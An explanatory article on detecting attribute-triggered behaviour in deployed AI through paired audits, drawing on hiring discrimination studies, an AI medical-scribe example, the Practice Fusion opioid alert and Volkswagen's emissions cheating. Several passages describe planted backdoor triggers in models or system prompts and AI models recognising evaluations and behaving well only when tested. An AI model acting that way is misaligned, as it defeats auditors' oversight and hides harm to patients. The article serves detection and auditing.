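# Detecting attribute-triggered behaviour in deployed AI through paired audit testing

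## What paired testing is and what it would look for in an AI system

A paired audit tests for unequal treatment. The auditor sends a system two inputs that match in every relevant respect except one, such as a patient's gender or an organisation's location, and compares the responses. Social scientists developed the method to study discrimination by landlords and employers, and researchers now use it on language models. Paired audits can expose behaviour that changes when a particular fact is present, even when users have no reason to suspect it.

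An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. Suppose an auditor records two consultations with the same script and actors. In both, a 58-year-old patient describes a cough, tiredness and six kilograms of weight loss, but the patient names company A as the insurer in the first recording and company B in the second. The note from the first recording lists all three symptoms. The note from the second leaves out the weight loss, and the doctor who signs it has no matching note to compare it with.

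The example is hypothetical, but AI scribes do omit important details. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians checked 356 notes from a scribe and found an accidental omission in 18% of them. One omission, which they rated near the top of the severity scale, was a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The physicians also looked for bias and reported it in only 4 notes. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because each physician judged one note at a time, and detecting unequal treatment requires comparing a note with what the scribe would have written for a different patient.

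### The parts of a test

In this example, the insurer is the *attribute*, a fact about a person, organisation or setting that an input reveals. The *cue* is whatever conveys the attribute. Here it is a spoken sentence, but it could also be a name, an explicit label or a dialect. The *base case* is the script with the insurer left blank, and filling the blank in two ways makes the *pair*. The *outcome* is the feature of the response that the auditor compares, here whether the note records the weight loss. A pair is *discordant* when its two members produce different outcomes.

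A *trigger* is the attribute, or combination of attributes, whose presence changes the system's behaviour. The change counts as attribute-triggered behaviour only if the task gives no reason for it, which takes some judgement to decide. Two notes should differ if the scribe writes the insurer's name under "billing", but the insurer has no bearing on whether the patient lost weight. An audit can miss a trigger that combines attributes. If the trigger is company B together with an age over 65, running the script with the 58-year-old will never set it off.

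There is a formal version of the idea. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, takes it from work by Kusner and colleagues on "counterfactual fairness". Write A for the attribute, X for everything else about the case, and Ŷ(a) for the system's output when the attribute is set to a. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output y and every alternative value a′,

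P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x).

The left side is the probability of a given output for a person as they are, and the right side is the probability of that output for the same person with only the attribute changed. Because both sides are probabilities, a system whose answers vary from run to run can produce two different notes without violating the equation.

### Why change only one thing

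An auditor could instead collect thousands of real notes and compare omission rates between company A's patients and company B's. A gap would be worth knowing about, but it would not show that the insurer caused it. Company B's patients may attend noisier clinics, or more of them may speak English as a second language. TechTarget, a trade outlet, reported on a study in which scribes performed less consistently than human clinicians in those conditions. A scribe that ignored insurance could therefore still write worse notes for company B's patients. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, describe the same obstacle in hiring, where employers see more of an applicant than survey data contain, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look different to the employer.

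Testers keep the noise, accent and symptoms the same within the pair, so any difference between the notes beyond what chance would produce must come from the cue. The cue may convey more than the intended attribute, however, since a name can suggest social class as well as race.

### From matched actors to written applications

*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces paired testing to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups in the United States began sending matched homeseekers to housing agents. In Britain, the sociologist Daniel used matched actors to test landlords and employers in work published in 1968, and Jowell and Prescott-Clarke introduced written applications a year later, according to *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002).

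In-person testers are trained people who present equal qualifications and record how the other side treats them. They can observe a great deal, such as how many flats an agent offered to show. But no two people match completely, and testers who know the study's purpose may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. A correspondence test uses written applications from fictitious people, so the researcher controls every word and can assign the names at random. However, it measures a narrower outcome, usually just the first reply.

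The best-known correspondence test is Bertrand and Mullainathan's. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, half under names such as Emily Walsh and half under names such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%. Most employers received four résumés, which had to differ from one another to look real, so the comparison depends on the random assignment of names across the whole sample.

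The results by advertisement show that a single pair can mislead. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody. Another 8.4% favoured the White-sounding names, and 3.5% favoured the African-American-sounding ones. A researcher who examined only one advertisement with unequal callbacks could therefore have concluded that employers favoured either group.

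### Strength, origin and intention

The résumé gap is a *graded* effect, in which the attribute shifts a rate by a few points and most individual cases come out the same. An effect would be *near-deterministic* if a scribe left out the weight loss almost every time the patient named company B. If the scribe omitted this symptom from one note in ten regardless of insurer, five omissions in five runs for company B would happen by chance once in 100,000 times. A handful of pairs would therefore be enough to detect the effect, provided the auditor had thought to vary the insurer. A rise from 10% to 13% would not be detectable in five runs or even fifty, and the auditor would need a power calculation to set the number of pairs.

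Such dependences also differ in their origin. A *learned association* is one the model picked up in training without anyone intending it. Rickman notes that language models can reproduce and even amplify biases in their training data. A scribe trained on less detailed notes about one insurer's patients might likewise write less about them. A *planted trigger* is a dependence that someone deliberately built or trained into the system; security researchers call it a backdoor. It could be in the model's weights, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation) or in ordinary code around the model.

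*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists insiders, a bad update and a compromised supply chain as routes for a backdoor. It cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If that account is right, individual employees have already had the access needed to plant a trigger.

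Auditors cannot safely infer intent from a strong effect or accident from a weak one. A saboteur who wanted to escape notice could make the trigger fire only one time in twenty, and lopsided training data can produce a very strong association. Some cases fall in between, such as a company that discovers a learned association and keeps it because it saves money.

A paired audit can establish that behaviour depends on an attribute, but not why it does or who intended it. Oh and Yinger give three explanations for why an agent might show a Black homeseeker fewer houses: the agent is prejudiced, wants to keep the business of prejudiced White customers, or uses race as a signal of something the agent cannot see, such as the risk of financial difficulty. All three would produce the same discordant pair. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) accordingly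 describes its subject as disparate treatment "however motivated".

Housing researchers have narrowed the possible explanations by checking whether discrimination varies with factors such as the agent's age or the price of the house. An auditor of the scribe could similarly check whether omissions for company B cluster around symptoms that lead to expensive tests. Such a pattern would suggest intent, but proof would have to come from elsewhere, such as change logs, training data or the people involved.

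### What changes when the subject is a language model

An audit of a language model is a correspondence test sent to software instead of people. The most obvious difference is that the tests are much easier to run. Bertrand and Mullainathan could send only as many résumés as each week's new job advertisements allowed, and their experiment took most of a year. If a model keeps no memory between sessions, an auditor can submit the same case thousands of times. The two members of a pair can also be identical except for the cue, whereas no employer would have found two such similar résumés believable.

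Scribes that take in live audio are slower to test because they process each consultation in real time. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and obtained 565 notes, which cost about $530 in model calls to check. The products also invented details that the recordings did not specify. In one note, a patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". A careful base case therefore states the patient's age and sex, so that the scribe does not invent different ones from one run to the next.

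Randomness is the second difference. At each step a language model computes a score zᵢ for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called temperature. A higher T spreads the choice more evenly. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which ought to make the output repeatable. In practice it often does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the main reason: servers process requests in batches, the size of the batch varies with traffic, and a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and with it the rounding. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, recounts the lab's demonstration. A thousand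 runs of a large open model at temperature zero gave 80 different completions, and all thousand became identical once the software no longer let batch size affect the arithmetic.

An auditor starts by measuring the *noise floor*, which is how often the system changes its answer when given the same input again. Noise alone will make the answers differ within some pairs, but those differences should favour each version of the input equally often. An imbalance is therefore evidence that the system is responding to the attribute. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same reasoning when they compared the 111 employers who favoured White-sounding names with the 46 who favoured African-American-sounding ones.

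*GYROval*, citing Miller, warns that setting the temperature to zero to suppress noise can distort the result. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.9 for one attribute and 0.6 for the other, at temperature zero it answers correctly for both and the gap disappears. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, a trivial difference becomes a total one, with the model always right for one attribute and always wrong for the other. It is therefore sensible to test at the settings the deployed product uses.

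A third difference is that the subject can change during the study. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. In just over four months they detected 37 suspected changes that no provider had confirmed. Two companies replied to their questions but declined to give details. An auditor who ran all the company A recordings in June and all the company B recordings in August could easily mistake an update for an effect of the insurer. Auditors should therefore send both members of a pair close together, in random order. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a set of 800 short requests whose answers serve as a fingerprint of the system. An auditor could also take this fingerprint before and after the test to check for changes. None of the three scribes that Fox and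 colleagues tested supplied a version number, so the findings are identified by date instead. A clean result likewise applies only to the system as it stood on the days of the test.

The outcome is also harder to measure. A callback is a yes-or-no result, but a clinical note is a page of prose that someone has to score, and differences in scoring can hide the effect being tested. When Fox and colleagues gave a reviewing model a strict instruction, it upheld 9.3% of the candidate errors in a sample of notes, compared with 79.0% of the same candidates under a lenient instruction.

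Omissions are especially hard to score. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), by the same team, tested AI judges on complete notes and copies with one fact removed. The judges ranked the incomplete copy lower 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%, compared with 79% to 94% for copies with an added or altered fact. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking each one against the note improved results, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission.

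Omissions are easier to detect in a paired audit because the auditor wrote the script and knows before the first run which facts belong in the note. The auditor can check whether the note records a specific fact, such as the weight loss, instead of searching for anything that might be missing. The auditor still has to decide in advance whether a mention under the wrong heading counts, because in a quarter of the rejected omission claims that Fox and colleagues re-examined, the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The auditor should also remove the insurer's name from the note before scoring, because a scorer who can see it may respond to the attribute too.

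## Fictitious job applications to 108 American employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not tell which employers favoured white-sounding names, because most had received only four résumés. An auditor of a deployed AI system needs a finding about that particular system. Kline and colleagues similarly wanted findings about individual companies, so they designed a much larger correspondence test.

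The researchers chose 108 firms, mostly from the Fortune 500, and sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each. Each firm's jobs were all in different counties, so no single manager or town could account for its result. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, sent a day or two apart. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with it belonged to one race. The researchers assigned sex, age, education and work history at random, without matching them within pairs. The outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

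Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across more than 83,000 applications.

### From a market average to individual firms

The researchers first calculated a gap for each firm by subtracting the contact rate for Black names from the rate for white names at each job, then averaging the differences across the firm's jobs. Chance alone could move a firm's gap by a couple of percentage points, so ranking firms by these raw gaps would have put some near the top merely because they were unlucky.

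The next step was to estimate how much the firms truly differed. Raw gaps vary partly because firms behave differently and partly by chance. The standard error of each gap measures the chance part, which can then be subtracted:

variance of true gaps ≈ variance of raw gaps − average squared standard error.

The square root of the result, which measures how much the gap varied between firms, was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. Firms with large gaps in one wave of the experiment also tended to have them in the other waves, which chance would not produce.

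Knowing the spread, the researchers could improve each firm's estimate by pulling it towards the average, a technique called shrinkage. In its simplest form the improved estimate is

w × (firm's raw gap) + (1 − w) × (average gap), with w = θ / (θ + s²),

where θ is the variance of the true gaps and s is the firm's standard error. A firm with a raw gap of 8 points and a standard error of 1.9 would get a weight of one half, and its estimate would fall to about 5 points. The researchers' preferred version also allows for a few firms with very large gaps. It reduced one clothing retailer's gap from 7.3 points to 4.5.

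Shrinkage estimates the size of a gap but does not settle whether a firm discriminates at all, so the researchers also calculated a p-value for each firm. This is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the firm treated both groups equally. Thirty-one firms had p-values below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about five.

To decide how many firms they could safely list, the researchers first estimated how many had no gap. The p-values of such firms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of discriminating firms cluster near 0, so the number of high p-values indicates how many firms have no gap. They estimated that at most 39% of the firms, or about 42 of the 108, had none. The 23 firms with the strongest evidence all had p-values of 0.0257 or less. Among 42 firms with no gap, 1.08 (2.57%) would be expected to have p-values that low by chance. Dividing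 1.08 by 23 gives an estimated false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, of 4.7%. Adding a 24th firm would have raised the rate above the researchers' 5% limit.

The limit applies to the list as a whole, so about one firm on it may be wrongly included, and the calculation does not identify which. The researchers tested only for gaps that disadvantaged Black applicants, because they had found no sign that any firm favoured them. A test for gaps in either direction would have listed only 8 firms. An auditor who does not know in which direction an AI system is biased would have to use this less powerful two-sided test.

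The 2022 paper did not name the companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named them and graded 97 of them. Its method places one firm below another only when the evidence for that order is strong, so the basic version produced only three grades for racial gaps. The researchers expected this version to put 3.9% of all pairs of firms in the wrong order. They cautioned that a poor grade was not a legal finding against the company.

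### Opposite effects that cancel

The average gender gap in contact rates was almost exactly zero, but the spread between firms was 2.7 points, larger than for race. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and the average alone would have hidden this difference in treatment. Clothing shops contacted applicants with male names about 6 points less often, while two wholesalers of durable goods contacted those with female names about 3 points less often.

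An AI audit can miss opposite effects in the same way. Suppose an auditor gives a scribe two scripts, one about chest pain and one about abdominal pain, and runs each 1,000 times with a female patient and 1,000 times with a male patient. The table shows how often the note leaves out a key symptom.

| Script | Female patient | Male patient | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 14% | 10% | +4 |
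| Abdominal pain | 10% | 14% | −4 |
| Both together | 12% | 12% | 0 |

The combined result suggests equal treatment, although the patient's gender affects the notes in both scripts. More runs would only measure the combined result of zero more precisely.

The auditor can find the problem by comparing scripts, without guessing which ones favour whom. One way is to split each script's runs into two halves, calculate the gender gap in each half and multiply the two gaps. If gender has no effect, the gaps are noise and the products average about zero. If the effects are real, the chest-pain script gives roughly +4 in both halves and the abdominal-pain script −4 in both, so each product is about 16. The square root of the average product, 4, is the typical size of the effect. Kline and colleagues used the same principle to compare gender gaps across waves and obtained a spread of 2.9 points, close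 to their main estimate.

Proving that firms differ is easier than identifying the ones responsible. Only one firm, a clothing retailer that favoured women, met the 5% limit for gender. Fourteen firms had p-values below 0.05, but as many as 83% of the 108 firms, or about 90, may have had no gender gap. That many firms would produce four or five p-values this low by chance, so up to a third of the 14 could be false positives.

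An average can also hide how widespread an effect is. A gap of 2 points could mean that every job at a firm disadvantages Black applicants slightly, or that a few jobs do so severely. If Δ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between jobs, the share of jobs that discriminate must be at least

Δ² / (Δ² + σ²).

Across the whole experiment, Δ was about 2.0 points and σ about 7.3, so there was discrimination in at least 7% of jobs. Among the 23 listed firms, there was discrimination in at least 20% of jobs.

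Whether a gap is spread evenly or concentrated in a few cases matters even more for an AI system. If a scribe's omission rate differs by 2 points between insurers, it may be slightly worse on every script, or it may fail completely on one script in fifty. A trigger that requires a second condition, such as age over 65, would produce concentrated failures. Auditors should therefore report results for each base case as well as the average.

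### What a few applications reveal about one job

A regulator may want to know whether an employer is discriminating in filling a single vacancy, but a tester can send only a handful of fictitious applications before the employer becomes suspicious. Kline and Walters (2021) developed methods for this case in *Reasonable Doubt*. They define a job as discriminating if its long-run callback rate differs by race, whether or not the employer has yet treated any applicant differently.

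An employer who receives two white and two Black applications might call back only the two white applicants. This pattern alone is weak evidence of discrimination, because an employer who ignored race and called back two of the four would choose both white applicants one time in six.

Results from other jobs can make the evidence about one job much stronger. Suppose 60 employers each call back exactly two of four applicants. If none of them discriminated, about 10 would call back both white applicants and neither Black one. If 40 do so, probably no more than about 10 of those 40 don't discriminate, so at least three quarters of them probably do. The statistician Bradley Efron calls this pattern across the market indirect evidence, while the callbacks at one job are direct evidence about that job.

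In the working-paper version, Kline and Walters (2020) applied this reasoning to an earlier experiment with 2,305 job listings for recent graduates. They estimated that at least 85% of the jobs that called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. Under a simpler model, in which a job discriminates either heavily or not at all, the estimate was 62%. This is below the supposed minimum, which shows how much such probabilities depend on modelling assumptions and sampling error.

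They also calculated how many discriminating jobs a regulator could catch by investigating only jobs with at least an 80% probability of discriminating. With four applications per job, the regulator would catch almost none. With ten, it would catch about 7.5%, and would investigate fewer than 0.2% of jobs that don't discriminate. A few applications per job can therefore support some accusations, but they can't show that a job doesn't discriminate, because the regulator would leave most discriminating jobs uninvestigated too.

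The same methods showed that gender affected callbacks in opposite directions at different jobs in Mexico City. Women's callback rate was 3 percentage points higher than men's on average, but Kline and Walters estimated that at least 9% of jobs discriminated against women and at least 19% against men.

An auditor of one deployed AI system usually has little indirect evidence, since there may be no large set of comparable systems with known results, but can collect far more direct evidence. Kline and Walters found that callbacks behaved like independent trials when a job received up to eight applications, but they expected hundreds to overwhelm an employer. A model without memory has no such limit, so the auditor can often answer the question with a thousand pairs from that system alone.

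Indirect evidence still matters when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one system in 1,000 contains a planted trigger, and a test always detects it but also flags 1% of clean systems. Among 100,000 systems, the test would flag 100 with the trigger and 999 without it, so only 9% of flagged systems would contain it. If the auditor repeated the test with fresh runs and false alarms were independent, 91% of the systems flagged twice would contain the trigger. However, repetition only reduces false alarms caused by chance, and a flaw in the base case would produce the same false alarm every time.

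### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even perfectly matched applications can mislead. Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) restated the conclusion that an audit can find discrimination where there is none or conceal discrimination that exists. The argument concerns what employers believe about traits that a résumé does not mention.

Suppose an employer calls back applicants it considers likely enough to meet a performance standard. Performance depends on stated qualifications and on unstated traits such as reliability. The employer believes that white and Black applicants are equally reliable on average, but that reliability varies more among white applicants. An applicant with a weak résumé can meet the standard only by being unusually reliable, which the employer believes is more common among white applicants, so white applicants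 with weak résumés get more callbacks than Black applicants with similar résumés. An applicant with a strong résumé falls short only by being unusually unreliable, which the employer also believes is more common among white applicants, so at this level Black applicants get more callbacks.

Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, gives the formal version:

P(callback, white) = Φ[(βX − c) / σ_W]

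P(callback, Black) = Φ[(βX + γ − c) / σ_B]

X is the stated qualification, β is its value to the employer, and c is the threshold the applicant must meet. The σ terms measure how much the unstated traits vary in each group. γ is the employer's adjustment for an applicant being Black, which is negative if the employer discriminates. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

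Suppose there is no penalty (γ = 0), and σ is 1.25 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. If the résumé is one unit below the bar, the callback rates are 21% for white applicants and 16% for Black applicants. If it is one unit above the bar, they are 79% and 84%, so the researcher's choice of résumé reverses the gap. The difference in variance could also hide a real penalty by offsetting it.

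Neumark's correction, published in 2012, requires applications that vary in quality. When unstated traits vary more, a stated qualification has less influence on whether an applicant meets the employer's threshold. If a certificate moves white applicants 0.4 units on the scale inside Φ and Black applicants 0.5 units, the ratio implies that σ is 1.25 times as large for white applicants. The researcher can then solve the equations for γ.

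The correction assumes that employers value the certificate equally for both groups. If they discount a Black applicant's certificate, that discount will look like a difference in variance. Researchers can partly check the assumption by varying several qualifications, because a difference in variance should change all their effects by the same ratio. The method also assumes normally distributed traits and a fixed threshold.

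Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten studies they found with suitable data. The housing results held up, but in the job-market studies, just over half of the estimates shrank to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as discrimination. Neumark argues that unequal treatment should not count if it comes only from a difference in variance, since the group it favours depends on the résumés the researcher happened to send. Kline and colleagues count any influence of race on the decision. On either view, the name changed the employer's response to those particular résumés.

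### When both inputs are identical text

A paired audit of a language model avoids one part of the problem because the two prompts differ only in the cue, so the fictitious patient has no hidden traits for the model to detect.

Unequal variance can still affect the results, because a cue may make a model's answers more varied. Suppose a model rates the urgency of cases from 0 to 10, and its ratings average 6 for both men and women but have a standard deviation of 1.25 for men and 1 for women. If a clinic refers every patient rated above 7, about 21% of the men and 16% of the women are referred. If it refers everyone rated above 5, about 79% of the men and 84% of the women are. This difference in spread affects patients and, unlike variation in job applicants' unstated traits, is part of the system's behaviour.

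The auditor can detect it by recording the ratings as well as the referrals. Running each prompt repeatedly shows both the average rating and the spread, so the auditor doesn't need to infer the variance from a statistical model. If the system returns only a yes or no, the auditor can instead vary the severity of the base case, because testing a single level could hide a real effect or mislead the auditor about its direction.

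It is harder to tell whether the model had a legitimate reason to respond to the cue. A patient's sex can indicate medical facts that the prompt leaves out, so a model that uses it to fill the gap may be reasoning correctly, even when the paired prompts are otherwise identical. Neumark notes that employers have less reason to rely on assumptions about a group when a résumé contains more information. Similarly, an auditor can include the relevant test results and medical history in the base case, so that the model has less reason to infer them from the patient's sex.

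## Two earlier cases of hidden conditions in software: an opioid alert and Volkswagen's engines

From 2016 to 2019, an alert in clinical software prompted American doctors to consider opioids based on patients' pain scores, and a company that sold opioids had paid for it. A test showing that the software responded to pain would have alarmed nobody, because clinical software should do that. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a different hidden condition. They kept their pollution within the legal limit in official tests but not on the road. In both cases, people had deliberately built in a condition that users could not see, though neither system was a language model.

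### A pain alert paid for by an opioid manufacturer

Practice Fusion gave clinicians its electronic health records software for free. It earned money partly by letting drug companies sponsor alerts, which appear while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggest tests or treatments. In January 2020 the company admitted taking a kickback for one of these alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, refers to the payer only as "Pharma Co. X". Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, compared documents and identified the payer as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty that November. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, Purdue had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million, and Purdue's chairman admitted that one purpose was to sell more extended-release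 opioids. These release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release versions.

The alert had three parts. The first encouraged staff to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for any patient with a chronic pain diagnosis, or at least two scores of four or more in the previous three months. The third told the doctor to write a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had reported pain of four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. The doctor chose from an alphabetical menu that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and opioids. Purdue's marketers had asked for the menu to mention extended-release opioids.

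The alert went live in July 2016 and fired about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. It reached 97,000 clinicians in its first five months.

How investigators found the scheme remains unclear. Christina Nolan, the US attorney for Vermont, said her office had discovered it but did not say how, according to the Associated Press' *US Attorney Announces $145M Settlement in Opioid Case*. Seven Days adds that the investigation began as a civil inquiry. Neither account attributes the discovery to a suspicious doctor or a test of the software.

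Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlements also covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case on condition that an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alert. In 2022 they alleged that Practice Fusion had failed to replace this organisation after it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid a further $200,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

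### What a paired audit would have found

Suppose an auditor had entered two fictitious patients into the software, identical except for their pain scores. One reported a 3 at two visits a month apart, and the other reported a 4 at both. Only the second patient's record would have triggered the prompt for a follow-up plan. Because the alert followed fixed rules, this single pair would have been enough to show that it depended on the pain score. The auditor would have needed to enter both visits, because in a patient without chronic pain, one score of 4 in an otherwise empty record would not have triggered the second or third part of the alert.

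This result would not have revealed Purdue's involvement. Doctors have good reason to follow up repeated pain, so the pair would have suggested that the software worked. Swapping the patient's gender or insurer would probably have revealed nothing, since the alert's published conditions include neither. The menu also did not name a brand. By its own account to Practice Fusion, Purdue held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it could profit from a prompt that promoted the whole class.

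The software's main fault was that it offered the same menu to patients who needed different treatment. An auditor could have found this by reversing the usual test, varying a fact that *should* affect the advice and checking whether the advice changed. Medical guidance identifies such facts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published an opioid guideline four months before the alert went live, and staff at both companies read it. The alert was also supposed to follow a federal quality measure for pain care. The table compares the alert with this guidance.

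| Patient | Guidance | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Has never taken opioids | If opioids are necessary, start with immediate-release ones | Listed both kinds together |
| Has had two separate episodes of short-term pain | Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Listed extended-release opioids |
| Has chronic pain that other treatments might control | Prefer treatments without opioids | Listed opioids on an equal footing |
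| Reports pain once and has no chronic condition | Write a follow-up plan | Did not prompt for a plan |

For the first row, the auditor could compare a patient who has never taken opioids with one who has taken immediate-release opioids daily for a month. The guideline treats them differently, so identical menus would be a warning sign. For the last row, the auditor could map the alert's conditions by testing every combination of scores from two visits. With 11 possible scores per visit, there are only 121 combinations to test and compare with the quality measure.

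A mismatch with the guidance would not have proved that anyone had paid for it, because a careless developer could have produced the same menu. In *Blame It on the Bot*, Robbins and Pietragallo (2025) expect investigators of medical AI to combine tests on synthetic patients with emails and records of design decisions.

In Practice Fusion's case, the emails revealed the motive. One employee complained that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main aim. Another had calculated that Purdue would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it spent. An audit could not have uncovered these emails, but finding that the alert repeatedly departed from guidance in favour of one class of drug would have justified asking for them.

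Such records matter even more when the software is a trained model. An inspector with access could have read Practice Fusion's conditions because they were written rules, but a trained model may have no line of code containing the condition. Robbins and Pietragallo report that the Justice Department has already sent subpoenas to drug and digital health companies about AI tools in health records that prompt doctors to recommend particular treatments.

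An auditor also has to measure the right outcome. In this case, the harm came from the prescriptions that followed the alert, not from the menu on the screen. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The criminal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), goes further and attributes tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alert. If the companies did not randomly assign clinicians to receive the alert, some of the difference in prescribing rates may reflect which clinicians they chose.

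On a conference poster, the companies presented a more flattering measure, reporting that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They left out actual prescriptions. The alert had led clinicians to write thousands more care plans each month, so the number listing opioids could have risen even as the share fell. If the total had doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, for example, the number listing opioids would have risen from 331 to 404.

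### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

An auditor of Practice Fusion's software could have expected it to treat a fictitious patient like a real one. The tests of Volkswagen's cars show that auditors can't safely assume every system will treat a test like real use.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. European researchers had already found that such cars emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the standard test, in which a car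 drives on rollers at prescribed speeds, at the state's certification laboratory.

The US limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. In the laboratory, Vehicle A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and Vehicle B 0.016, so both passed. On the road, Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times. Vehicle A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both cars as Volkswagens.

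In this pairing, the same car supplied both members, and the attribute that varied was whether it was undergoing an official test. The comparison was less tidy than two prompts that differ by one word, because the road also brought hills, traffic and different measuring equipment. The researchers could rule out some of these explanations:

- They ran the portable instruments alongside the laboratory's own on Vehicle B to check their accuracy.
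- They started the road tests with warm engines, while the laboratory test included a cold start, which normally increases emissions. This difference should have made the road results look better.
- They drove a third car, Vehicle C, on the same routes. It stayed at or below the limit on all but the mountain road, so ordinary driving did not make compliance impossible.

Other results could have had an innocent explanation. Vehicle C exceeded the limit about tenfold on the mountain road. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Their measurements showed a large gap between test and road emissions, but not that anyone had intended it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency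 accused Volkswagen of installing software that weakened pollution controls outside official tests, and the company admitted it.

The laboratory figure for Vehicle A came from only two runs, but the gap between laboratory and road was large enough to make up for this. The runs varied by about 0.006 grams per kilometre, while the gap was at least 0.6.

### Making an audit resemble ordinary use

If regulators had compared Volkswagens running on two brands of fuel only in the laboratory, both would have passed and the comparison would have shown no difference. An AI audit can fail in the same way if the system behaves well whenever it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that some AI models can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use.

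Even partial recognition can hide an effect. Suppose a system treats both members of a pair equally whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of the audit's pairs. Then

measured gap = (1 − r) × true gap.

If the true gap is 10 percentage points and the system recognises 80% of the test pairs, the auditor will measure a gap of only 2 points. Detecting this smaller gap would take about 25 times as many pairs, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap. If the system recognises every pair, the audit will not detect the gap however many pairs it uses.

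Audit inputs should therefore resemble the traffic that the system normally receives. This conflicts with one of the main advantages of testing software, the ability to send thousands of nearly identical requests in an hour, which makes a clean comparison but looks nothing like ordinary use. An auditor can compromise by writing many different base cases and sending them through the product's normal interface over several days, with the two members of each pair sent close together in time. For an AI scribe, the recordings should include the interruptions and small talk of a real consultation, identical in both members of the pair.

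The auditor can also vary whether a test looks like a test, as the road measurements did. The scribe would process four versions of each consultation, with either company A or company B as the insurer and either a realistic or an obviously artificial recording. If the notes for company B omit more symptoms than those for company A only when the recordings are realistic, the trigger is the combination of company B and a recording that doesn't look like a test.

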